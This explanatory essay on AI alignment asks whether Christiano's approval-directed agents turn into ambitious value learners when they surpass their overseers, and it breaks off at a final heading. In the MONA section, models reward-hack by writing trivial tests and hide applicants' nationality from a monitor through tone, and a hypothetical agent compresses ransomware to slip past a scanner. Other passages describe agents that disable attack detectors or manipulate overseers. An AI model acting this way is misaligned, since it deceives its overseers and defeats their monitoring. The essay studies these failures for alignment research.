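# Do approval-directed agents become ambitious value learners when they exceed their overseers?

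## What is an approval-directed agent, and how does it differ from a value learner?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting how highly a human overseer would rate it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want), proposed the design in 2014. Most early alignment researchers assumed that a powerful AI would have some goal and looked for ways to make that goal agreeable to humans. This is hard because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may resist anyone who tries to fix it. Christiano suggested that an AI might not need such a goal if, at each step, it could do what a sensible person would consider good.

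Critics reply that approval-direction works only while the overseer can judge what the agent proposes. They argue that once the agent can devise plans its overseer cannot follow, it has to be guided by what a much wiser, hypothetical overseer would think, and working out what that overseer would want is the problem that approval-direction was meant to avoid.

### The rule

Christiano explained his proposal using a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. His blog post survives as *Approval directed agents*, a copy hosted by the former reference site Arbital. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can be a person alone or a person with help.

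A goal-directed agent works from a function U that gives a value to each possible world w, meaning a whole course of events. It chooses

the action a that maximizes E[ U(w) | do(a) ]

where E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of and "do(a)" means "given that the agent does a". In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* Christiano set this beside the approval rule. With V(a) for the rating Hugh would give to action a, Arthur chooses

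the action a that maximizes E[ V(a) ]

The formula no longer includes possible worlds, but forecasts of the future still affect Arthur's decisions through Hugh's judgment. Christiano wants Hugh to rate action a above action b whenever he expects a to have the better consequences.

Suppose the owner of a garage tells an agent to paint all the cars pink, an instruction taken from a discussion on Arbital. Ten cars on the lot belong to the owner and two belong to customers (the numbers here are only for illustration). A goal-directed agent whose utility function U counts pink cars paints all twelve, because twelve scores higher than ten. An approval-directed agent treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the owner would approve of. It predicts a rating of perhaps 0.9 for painting the owner's cars and close to 0 for touching the customers' cars, so it paints only the ten.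 The goal-directed agent's mistake is arguably a fault in U, which could have included a penalty for angering customers, but whoever writes U has to think of the customers beforehand. The approval-directed agent only needs an owner who would object on seeing the plan.

The rules also lead to different actions when U is right and Hugh is wrong. In chess, where the goal is easy to state, a goal-directed agent plays the best move it can find, while Arthur plays the move it expects Hugh to like best. If Hugh is a club player who cannot see why a sacrifice works, Arthur will not play it.

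Hugh's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by approving only of crossings that Arthur knows to be safe. He can also grade the mistakes, for example by giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for needless caution and 0 for a collapse. Waiting then has a slightly higher expected rating than driving. Christiano recommends doing both. Grading the mistakes means rating actions by the value of their possible outcomes, as far as Hugh knows it, so Hugh's ratings reintroduce part of U.

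### Acting on a prediction

Hugh doesn't need to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what he would say. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents and, in Christiano's picture, spend the day on the beach. The simplest version assumes a system that can assign probabilities to English sentences. For each available action, the programmer has the system suppose that Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. The system estimates the rating he would give and takes the action with the highest estimate.

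In a version closer to present machine learning, Hugh labels some actions and a model learns to predict his labels for the rest. Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that had to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could have labeled examples with the method he preferred, trained a model to predict his choice, and let the model request more labels when it was unsure. When the stakes are high, Christiano would have Hugh sometimes require Arthur to actually consult him, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also consult him when it wrongly believes it knows.

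Because the rating is hypothetical, Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had advantages that the real Hugh lacks. *Elicited approval* is the rating the overseer would give now, with present knowledge and ordinary time to think. *Approval on reflection* is the rating the overseer would give after more thought, information or help, and it is undefined until someone specifies how much more. Christiano's rule already uses approval on reflection, because it includes the words "considered at length". His worked version sets the amount at a few hours, but he also mentions powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and very long stretches of time.

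An agent that maximizes the score a person eventually gives has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person, but Arthur is not trying to bring about a high rating. Following an earlier discussion by Abram Demski, Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that the approval-directed agent evaluates its plans by the overseer's current judgment, and the overseer would currently disapprove of a plan to brainwash him. In practice a learned imitation of the overseer has to do the evaluating, and Byrnes considers it an open problem what happens when the imitation and the person disagree. Training can also bring back the incentive to manipulate. Christiano concedes that if a person reviews and scores proposed actions, the system has an incentive to find actions whose mere description distorts the person's judgment.

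*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a training method with a similar target. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to raise the reward for the present step plus the expected rewards for all later steps. MONA counts only the present step, and adds to its immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without using the action's actual consequences. The researchers had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them, with exactly the same supervision under both methods. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA collected less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The task had only two steps,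 and the researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, so the result is only weak evidence about very capable agents. It does show that the two rules lead to different behavior in an actual trained system.

### Value learners, ambitious and narrow

A value learner is a system that infers what people want and helps them get it. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano observed that researchers apply this description to two quite different projects, which he placed at opposite ends of a spectrum.

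*Ambitious value learning* means learning a person's values well enough to pursue them over the long term and in unfamiliar situations, without further guidance. The system could carry on if the person died, and could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted if humanity disappeared. Over months and years, it might pursue subgoals the person would never have chosen, because it judged that they better served the person's ultimate goals.

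*Narrow value learning* means learning the subgoals and instrumental values a person is acting on. For example, the system learns that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone. It may correct a mistake the user would recognize, such as a double booking, but it does not conclude that the user would be better off without the appointment.

Ambitious value learning is hard even in principle. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and in many such cases Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about what a person wants. The system would also have to extend those answers to subjects people have barely formed a view on, such as population ethics (how to value the creation of new lives) or technologies that nobody has foreseen. Narrow learning avoids most of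 these problems, but Christiano was unsure that anything less ambitious would be enough in the end, because people will eventually want machines to carry out plans much better than any human plan.

Rohin Shah, in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), defines a narrow value learner as a system that does what people want within some domain, whether or not it represents their preferences internally. Shah agreed with a commenter that approval-directed agents count as narrow value learners under this definition, whereas Christiano treats the two as separate but related. Shah's definition also makes narrowness a matter of degree. A system that learns what food someone likes covers a tiny domain, and one that helps with the person's life goals covers a large one. If the domain included all possible situations, the narrow learner would behave as a successful ambitious learner would.

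In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano groups three kinds of agent together. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take. He calls all three "act-based agents" (a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky) because they work from the user's short-term, instrumental preferences. He says their shared drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user, so they do not take an action if the user cannot see how it helps.

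*Indirect normativity* is the strategy of specifying what an AI should value by describing a process that would determine it, instead of stating the values. The EA Forum's entry on the term gives the example of appealing to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the strategy at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Christiano, who had tried to formalize it in 2012, presented approval direction as a related but more practical approach.

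### What Christiano claimed for the design

A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, because by its own standards there is nothing to correct. The same can happen with a bad decision theory (a rule for choosing in light of what one's choices bring about) or bad starting probabilities. An approval-directed agent locks in very few such assumptions. It may reason badly for a while, but Christiano argues in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that it will not try to make later systems share its assumptions, and that it will drop them if the overseer would approve of dropping them. This argument depends on the overseer's ability to recognize a bad assumption by its results.

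Christiano also expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is feeling apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially, Arthur will behave listlessly and somebody will notice, but Arthur won't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values and hide it. Even an agent with a very vague understanding of people can predict that they would not approve of being killed. An agent whose understanding is even roughly right will ask questions and avoid manipulating people, which gives them the chance to improve it.

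Yudkowsky disagreed, according to a comment by Christiano on Arbital. He argued that a system that predicts human judgments might come to model people as maximizers of some formal quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and take a fatal action that scores well on it. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, and that the system should be able to notice this. Ryan Carey, replying on the same page, accepted Christiano's optimism for the kinds of actions humans ordinarily take, but doubted it for an agent that searches hard for the best-scoring action. Carey's doubt is more troubling because Arthur's rule is such a search. An agent that picks the action with the highest of many predicted ratings tends to pick one whose rating it has overestimated.

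The remaining advantage is *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to accept and assist correction, including being changed or shut down. A goal-directed agent that expects to do more good by running has a reason to keep running, but Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate that most highly. Christiano discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers dismantling its user's brain to learn the user's preferences more exactly, and remarks that predicting the user's disapproval does not require great intelligence. He admits that this does not explain how an agent could doubt its own judgment, as a cautious reasoner would, because Arthur relies on Hugh to do the doubting.

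### The lesser of two abilities

All of these advantages come from Hugh's role in the rule, and so does its main drawback. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so, Christiano wrote, the quality of its decisions cannot exceed the lesser of their abilities. This limit doesn't matter while Arthur is the less able of the two. But if Arthur is so able that it knows exactly what Hugh will say, it does whatever Hugh would have instructed. Christiano thought this a serious problem but a safe one, because Arthur would fail to use all of its intelligence, and people could fix that by trial and error.

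The loss can be large. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that looked like a blunder to the best players watching but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent relying on its overseer's foresight instead of its own would find it difficult, if not impossible, to discover such a move. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who set out Google DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between AI and its overseers widens.

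The first worry Christiano listed in 2014 was whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one, or whether that would take an extremely powerful overseer. He called himself cautiously optimistic. If the ability of the overseer, Hugh, caps that of the agent, Arthur, then anyone who wants a more capable Arthur has to start with a more capable Hugh. It is unclear how much more capable Hugh would have to be, and whether any existing person could fill that role.

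## Why would a superhuman agent need an idealized overseer?

Some critics expect approval direction to collapse, that is, to turn into ambitious value learning, once the agent is more capable than its overseer. Their argument starts from the cap that Hugh puts on Arthur's ability:

1. The agent can devise plans that its overseer cannot follow.
2. The overseer's elicited approval of such plans does not track how good they are.
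3. An agent that has to compete with less safe designs must be able to take the good ones.
4. Only the approval of a better-informed overseer separates the good ones from the bad.
5. Defining that overseer is a form of indirect normativity.
6. So approval direction inherits the difficulties of indirect normativity.

Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes described the capability problem in premises 1 to 3. Christiano himself raised premise 4 when he asked whether a useful approval-directed agent would need an extremely powerful overseer. Premises 5 and 6 come up in his disputes with critics. Of these critics, Yudkowsky came closest to asserting the whole argument, though his reasoning was different.

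### Plans the overseer cannot follow

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski agreed that approval direction gets around the agent's incentive to manipulate its overseer, but saw two new problems. It is unclear why anyone should trust the learned model of the overseer's judgments, or how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead.

Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* restates the problem of competing in terms of what the human knows. Byrnes calls it an "alignment tax", the performance that developers give up for safety. Suppose an AI is trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology and considers the idea "What if I try exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances?" The AI needs to know whether this is worth pursuing. The overseer has no idea what the words mean, so neither the overseer nor a learned imitation of the overseer can tell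 it.

An overseer who judges only finished work could ignore the theory and check whether the device functions. But an AI working toward a favorable verdict has a reason to fake the device. Approval direction removes this reason by making the overseer's judgment part of the agent's planning, but this also means the overseer's ignorance can block an idea before anyone has tried it.

The number of plans to judge makes oversight harder still. Byrnes notes that a person going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and he expects a useful amount of AI work to need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI will also frame its plans in terms of its own model of the world, which people may be unable to understand.

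A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the barrier is so firm, since the AI was not born with the strange concept either. If the concept is nonsense, the overseer should reject the plan. Otherwise, the AI built it from other concepts that are hopefully easier to understand. Developers could then reward the AI for explanations that a simulated overseer understands well enough to rerun the experiments. This seems right for a concept that takes a week to teach. It helps less when the agent's knowledge consists of complicated regularities in its training data, and Christiano has warned that hints from the agent may not be enough to reveal those to an overseer.

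Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1 alone, because people often judge well what they don't understand. A passenger who knows nothing about aerodynamics can tell whether the plane landed. How badly elicited approval fails therefore depends on the subject. Another commenter asked Byrnes whether this explains why John von Neumann and Terence Tao chose mathematics, where others can check the results, over philosophy or long-term strategy, where they mostly can't. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but that such people probably also just enjoy thinking about mathematics. A third participant objected that strategy is testable, because we eventually see whether the goals were achieved. That is true, but the result comes too late for an approval-directed agent, which needs its rating before it acts.

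### Three plans

Suppose, in an invented example, that Arthur has to cut a factory's energy costs and has found three plans. Insulating the pipes is worth 5, and Hugh rates it 5. A new catalyst is worth 9, but Hugh can't follow the chemistry and sees mainly the expense, so he rates it 2. A new maintenance schedule is worth −20 because it lets corrosion build up out of sight until the factory fails, but it looks like an easy saving to Hugh, so he rates it 8.

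| Plan | True worth | Elicited rating | Rating if Hugh rejects what he does not understand | Informed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the pipes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New catalyst | 9 | 2 | Rejected | 9 |
| New maintenance schedule | −20 | 8 | Rejected, if he notices | −20 |
| **Arthur picks** | | Schedule (−20) | Pipes (5) | Catalyst (9) |

Under elicited ratings, Arthur picks the maintenance schedule because Hugh overrated it. Hugh also underrated the catalyst. That mistake alone would have led Arthur to insulate the pipes, for a loss of 4 compared with the best plan. Overrating the schedule raises the loss to 29. Christiano predicted that an approval-directed agent would merely fail to use all of its intelligence, which describes the effect of underrating the catalyst but not of overrating the schedule.

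Yudkowsky was worried about plans like the schedule. In an exchange with Christiano under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he said he expected any concrete approval-directed design to fail by finding a proposal that the agent correctly predicted the operator would approve, but that would kill the operator. The agent would find it because its search favors extreme cases that people approve by mistake. In the factory, the more maintenance schedules Arthur considers, the more likely it is to find one whose faults Hugh can't see.

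Rejecting whatever he doesn't understand would protect Hugh only if he noticed that he doesn't understand the schedule. Arthur would then insulate the pipes and get 5. But Hugh rated the schedule 8 because he thought he understood it. If he goes on thinking so, his rule excludes the catalyst but not the schedule, and Arthur picks the schedule again. Christiano has acknowledged that it isn't clear what it means to accept only the actions one understands, because any real action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't.

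Suppose that Hugh does notice, but can't tell plans like the catalyst from plans like the schedule. If a fraction p of them are good, approving one at random is better than insulating the pipes only when

9p − 20(1 − p) > 5

which means that p has to be above 25/29, or about 86%. Below that, Hugh is right to reject them all. Above it, he could approve opaque plans on the strength of their track record, without understanding any of them. People often do this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

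Christiano distrusts using a track record to separate good plans from bad, which seems to avoid premise 4 by removing the need for a better-informed overseer. He distrusts it because the agent may know why an action that seemed to work was in fact bad. In his example, an owner rewards an AI whenever there seems to have been no attack on a computer system. The AI can build an excellent record by disabling whatever would have detected attacks instead of stopping them.

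Hugh could also settle for the pipes, but under premise 3 he would then lose out to a developer whose less cautious system gets the 9. Christiano accepts a version of this premise. He supposes that some action has good results, but that working out why is very hard. An agent that may act only for reasons its overseer understands can never take that action. Giving the overseer more help may not solve the problem until the agent is much more capable, and by then there will be more sophisticated actions whose reasons are even harder to find. Hugh's agent would therefore be at a disadvantage at every level of ability.

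This depends on how much the lost plans are worth. If the catalyst were worth 5.1, a careful developer could ignore it. It also depends on what people want the agent for. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out a series of limited orders from people, and such a system needs only enough power for those orders. If the job only requires insulating the pipes, the catalyst's extra 4 points don't matter.

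### How much better informed?

Informed ratings solve the problem in the factory even if they are imperfect. Suppose that extra information moves each of Hugh's ratings a fraction t of the way from his elicited rating to the plan's true worth. His rating of the pipes stays at 5, the catalyst gets 2 + 7t, and the schedule gets 8 − 28t. Arthur picks the schedule until t reaches about 0.11, then the pipes until about 0.43, and the catalyst after that. Hugh's ratings therefore need to move only about a tenth of the way to avoid the disaster, and less than half of the way to get the best plan.

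Real information won't arrive so evenly, and Hugh might learn about the savings long before the corrosion. The thresholds also depend on Arthur's ability. If a more capable Arthur finds an equally bad schedule that Hugh would rate 20, the schedule's rating becomes 20 − 40t, and Hugh needs about 38% of the missing information just to avoid disaster. Hugh needs to know more as Arthur gets better at searching, but this alone doesn't show that he ever has to know everything.

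Premise 4 can therefore mean two things. The weaker claim is that the overseer must be better informed than Hugh is now, which is hard to deny if Arthur is to carry out plans like the catalyst safely. The stronger claim is that the overseer must be an *idealized overseer*, a hypothetical version of Hugh with far more knowledge, time and reasoning ability than any real person. The argument for collapse depends on the stronger claim, or at least on the overseer needing more information than any real overseer could have.

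If no real person qualifies, someone has to describe an idealized overseer whose ratings Arthur should predict, which is a form of indirect normativity. A few years of operation would show whether a catalyst was a good idea, so its entry in the column of true worths seems unproblematic. But no measurement settles the worth of a plan that would change what the factory's workers want from their lives, or benefit people now at the expense of people in a century. The worth of such a plan may be no more than what Hugh would say after enough thought, and the designer has to decide how much thought is enough and under what conditions. One critic of approval direction objected that it must still learn or specify what "considered it at length" means, so it isn't obviously much more robust than the alternatives.

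Christiano grants part of this. He wrote on Arbital that thinking for a very long time might change a person's priorities, and that this is a particularly severe problem for his earlier formalization of indirect normativity, which involved a "truly outlandish process of reflection." He thought it might also be a problem for approval direction, but a much less severe one, because a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions are close to real life. But Hugh won't learn the chemistry of the catalyst in a few hours at a desk, and judging a superhuman plan may take far more reflection than seems safe.

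### Yudkowsky's route to the same conclusion

The exchange on Arbital was about Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of AI, a genie, which carries out limited orders, and a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. Christiano proposed a way to turn a genie into the most similar act-based agent, a wider group that includes approval-directed agents. When the genie would have consulted a person, the new system usually predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction, consulting the person only occasionally. Christiano claimed that this system would fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have, or if the prediction was wrong. He added that using approval direction here, instead of imitating the person's instructions, might raise further concerns, depending on the setup.

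Yudkowsky thought that relying on predictions of people's answers gave up most of the genie's safety. Without knowing what people value, a genie can try to avoid needless effects and report any large ones it expects, so that people can check them. A system that relies on predictions would have to predict what people would count as harm so well that there is no point in checking. Yudkowsky said that Bostrom would call this a sovereign, and he thought it more likely than not that it would be much harder to build than a genie. His argument applies whenever predictions replace the person's answers, even if the overseer can follow the plans, because the predictions then have to cover everything the person would have caught.

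Christiano replied that mistaken predictions would mostly be harmless, as he had argued for approval direction in general. He also doubted that a genie could avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm. He thought consulting a person about every longer-term decision would quickly become impractical.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how predicting a human's judgment could fail badly. A human can look into ten barrels, and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human finds this mistake ridiculous, but the guess was sensible given the data. The barrels stand for parts of human judgment that earlier examples don't settle. An ambitious value learner has the same problem when it extends a person's values to new situations. If Yudkowsky is right, approval-directed agents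 share at least this problem, whether or not the overseer is idealized.

### What collapse can mean

The claim that approval direction collapses into ambitious value learning can be about the agent's target, its designer's difficulties or its behavior.

The target is the same if a perfect approval-directed agent and a perfect ambitious value learner would choose the same actions for the same reasons. Suppose that Hugh knows everything Arthur knows, and that he rates each action by how good he expects its consequences to be. Then

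V(a) = E[ U(w) | do(a) ]

where U is Hugh's fully informed view of how good each possible world is. Maximizing his approval is now the same as maximizing U. This takes premises 1 to 4, with the overseer in premise 4 fully idealized. It also assumes that Hugh's ratings take in consequences far into the future. If he rates only whether an action does what he wants this week, V contains much less than his full values, however well informed he is.

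The claim about difficulties depends on all six premises, but not on the target being the same. To ask what Hugh would say about the factory after a year of study, the designer already has to choose what he studies, who teaches him and what to do if he loses interest in factories. The target could also be the same without the same difficulties. Christiano expected people to move to more powerful overseers gradually because, as he wrote on Arbital, small changes are more predictable and increasingly powerful assistants can help with each one. If those changes led to the same target as idealized reflection, nobody would have had to define it beforehand.

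An agent behaves the same as a goal-directed system if it pursues long-term goals as persistently, even against the wishes of the people around it. This sameness can be shown from premises 1 to 4 and the equation above, without premises 5 and 6. If someone gave the designer a perfect idealized Hugh, the difficulties of definition would disappear, but Arthur would still act as a maximizer of U.

Idealizing the overseer matters most for corrigibility. Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate that most highly, but Christiano notes on Arbital that the user might make exceptions for extreme cases in which the AI has good information. With an idealized overseer, Arthur acts on the approval it predicts a better-informed Hugh would give. It may predict that this Hugh would want it to keep running even when the real Hugh wants it off. The exceptions could then cover most of the cases in which the real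 and idealized Hugh disagree.

Other worries about behavior don't depend on any of the six premises. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice asks whether approval-directed agents turn out to be goal-directed. They still maximize the overseer's approval, so they might try to trick the overseer into giving it. The best way to predict the overseer might also involve creating reasoners inside the agent that have their own goals and eventually take over.

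One of Christiano's answers, in IssaRice's summary, is that the agent searches over individual actions, so a series of steps that ends in brainwashing the overseer would happen only if each step got high approval by itself. This protection depends on how broad a single action can be. Christiano sometimes treats "help me stay in control" as a single action, and the agent has to plan a long series of steps to carry that out.

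### Where the replies disagree

One reply is that judging an action takes less idealization than judging an outcome. On this view, Hugh still has to know more than he does now, but premise 4 is false in the strong form that collapse requires. Another reply is that AI assistants can make the real Hugh well enough informed, which would make premise 5 false because nobody would have to define a hypothetical overseer. People who would limit approval to narrow matters reject premise 3, at least for those tasks, and accept that the agent will pass up some good plans. Byrnes, who doubts that the assistants will work, looks instead at how people take pride in living up to a role model, but doesn't claim that this solves the capability problem.

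All of these replies can accept premise 2, that an overseer's present ratings are a poor guide to plans he can't follow. Researchers can partly measure how poor by asking people to rate work they can't fully check, then comparing the ratings with the work's actual quality.

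## What happens if the overseer is left as it is?

A developer who doesn't want to use an idealized overseer can have the agent act on elicited approval, the rating Hugh would give today, and accept the results, which depend on how Hugh rates plans he can't understand. He could reject them, approve the ones that resemble past successes, or approve whatever looks good to him.

### Rejecting what he does not understand

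In an online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano why the overseer can't rate any action low if it can't see the rationale. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but Dai thought this was acceptable because developers could strengthen the overseer later. Christiano answered that such an agent would not be competitive, because it could never take an action that works for reasons its overseer can't find. He thought it plausible that intelligent behavior in humans depends heavily on such actions.

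Dai had thought the 2014 design was the cautious one, in which Hugh rates an action highly only if he can foresee its good consequences himself. Christiano replied that the discussion had mixed several proposals together. Sometimes he was explaining why the cautious design would lose to its competitors, and sometimes why the obvious way of making it competitive would be unsafe.

Dai then suggested a gentler test, in which Hugh asks how much he would approve of an action if he had thought of it himself. He would sometimes approve an action with bad effects he hadn't foreseen, but people who make their own decisions do that too. Christiano thought the cases were different because someone who works out a sophisticated plan understands why it works, unless he was lucky or found it with a very powerful search. Christiano considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason. An agent that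 searches for high ratings is more likely than a manager drawing up his own maintenance schedule to find one whose faults the manager can't see.

Another participant proposed using many models to screen plans. Developers would divide Hugh's rated examples into 30 groups, train a model on every combination of 10 groups, and drop any plan that at least one model rejects. If 20 of the examples have wrong labels, at least 10 groups contain no errors, so at least one model was trained only on correct labels. The participant meant this only as an illustration. It would take about 30 million models, and each is another chance to reject a good plan. It also protects only against scattered mistakes, because if Hugh misjudges a whole class of plans, wrong labels can turn up in every group.

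Research on MONA, the training method that rewards each step by an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, partly shows how much performance the cautious policy loses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's rating of a step accurately forecasts how well he would do by taking over right after it, the agent does at least as well as the overseer from every starting point. Suppose Hugh usually looks at three chess moves before choosing. Arthur can compare all thirty legal moves by Hugh's judgment of the resulting positions, and can do this on every turn, so he may well beat Hugh. Christiano's cap, the lesser of the two abilities, therefore applies to Hugh's ability to judge positions more than to his ability to play. If the forecasts are those of a perfect player, the agent plays perfectly. The proof doesn't cover cases where Hugh's forecasts are wrong, and Arthur still has no reason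 to play a brilliant move that looks like a blunder to Hugh.

Farquhar and colleagues don't think this tradeoff is worth making today. They advise developers of current systems to look for bad behavior and correct it, and to reserve MONA for systems whose failures nobody can be sure of detecting. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner on its outgoing code catches it. If developers keep training the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. An agent trained with MONA gains nothing by compressing the code, because compression doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

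Whether a developer can keep to the cautious policy also depends on what other developers do. One participant in the discussion with Dai suggested that a decent person's level of moral reasoning might be enough to get an acceptable future, especially if the AI later handed control back. The reply was that judging whether people still understand and control their situation is harder than the moral reasoning, and that ordinary human judgment is good enough for it only if nobody else is building AI systems that reason more powerfully.

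### Approving what has worked before

Hugh could recover some of the lost plans by approving actions like those that turned out well before. Christiano conceded to Dai that people need this kind of reasoning, but said it brings back the danger, even for an approval-directed agent whose overseer rates every action in advance. Dai objected that a person working alone runs the same risk, since they might also keep a network defense that had only fooled the attack detector. This seems right, and it means the problem is trusting the detector. An agent makes the problem worse mainly by trying more things.

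An experiment with MONA shows how this can happen in training. A language model first had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so a model that could convey the nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor catching it would score higher.

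Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. One application listed an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the model wrote that her ratio of debt to income was very low. When the researchers made her English and changed nothing else, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Across the test applications, switching the nationality badly damaged the model's decisions. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and switching the label made little difference to its decisions. The monitor may have contributed little to the ordinary model's concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality,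 and the ordinary model still hid the nationality.

Until then, another language model had supplied the approval by judging the rewritten text. The researchers instead had a frozen model finish the task from that text and used the score of its decision as the approval. Training still counted only one step at a time, and the model being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self. But the cheating came back because the trained model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the text, which the frozen model would respond to.

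The result supports MONA's rule that the overseer must ignore a step's actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues arrange six ways of producing approval in a rough order of safety. At the safe end, the overseer predicts whether a step would help him if he had to finish the job himself. This is the most restrictive option, because he must be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect the best choice will often be for him to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without observing what it does next. At the other end, the overseer lets the plan run in the real world and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Hugh's track record ties approval to outcomes less closely than the frozen model does, since the results come from earlier actions. It still favors actions that resemble those that scored well, however they earned their scores.

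### Approving what looks good

If Hugh rates plans by how good they look, a more capable search finds more of his mistakes. Suppose all the plans Arthur considers are equally good, and Hugh's rating errors are random and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points, the highest of 1,000 by 3.2 and the highest of a million by 4.9. Hugh could probably tolerate errors that grow this slowly. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If one plan in a million is a disaster that Hugh would rate above everything else, an agent that considers 10 plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, while an agent that considers a million has a 63% chance.

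In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, used this problem to argue against approval-directed agents and every other design in which an AI's main motive is to find plans that some evaluator rates highly. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. In either case, he studies at first. But the boy who cares about her evaluation then notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the gym. As he becomes much more intelligent, he finds stranger flaws, which the boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for. For example, his model of her might give a score of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, to a plan of writing odd symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted.

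Turner considered the second boy's goal a different goal from the one his mother wanted, not a slightly inaccurate version of it. He also thought it foolish to build a machine in which one part tries to fool another. He expected the same failure with an evaluator that only had to recognize diamonds, planted flowers or a game of tic-tac-toe, so the problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

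Turner also did not think that a wiser evaluator would help. He considered a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years on each plan, and expected that some plan would include actions that impair their thinking and make them give it a huge score. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent. If he is right, replacing Hugh with an idealized overseer would not solve the problem.

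Turner's one concession to approval direction was that the agent searches over single actions, which are far fewer than plans. He expected the problem to be manageable if the agent had only a few actions to choose from. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he thought a smart agent would find some that badly mislead the evaluator.

Rohin Shah agreed that the danger was real, but said that giving the first boy his values can go wrong too. The boy might come to value challenging work, enroll in increasingly hard courses and get worse grades. A developer who wants an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for a picture of one. Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect to work well, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches for high ratings. Shah thought an evaluator can make errors too, as long as the agent can't exploit them.

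Shah also saw an advantage in ratings. An evaluator that doesn't know whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people find out. An agent with fixed values can't favor such a plan unless somebody built in that ability. For this reason, Shah said he would currently pick the agent that seeks ratings if he had to choose between the two designs. Another participant preferred to give the agent values directly, because an agent that wants ratings stays safe only while somebody restrains it, and doesn't itself want the restraint to hold.

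Turner and Shah never settled which agents the objection covers. Turner had sketched an agent that values diamonds, and Shah pointed out that it repeatedly modified its plan and kept the changes that its own evaluation scored higher. Turner said he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line. His argument is strong against an agent that searches a rich set of actions without limit, but it doesn't show that installing good values is any easier. A developer who leaves Hugh, the overseer, as he is can also restrict the agent's search or give it fewer actions to choose from, though both restrictions make the agent less useful.

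### Manipulating Hugh and misleading a model of him

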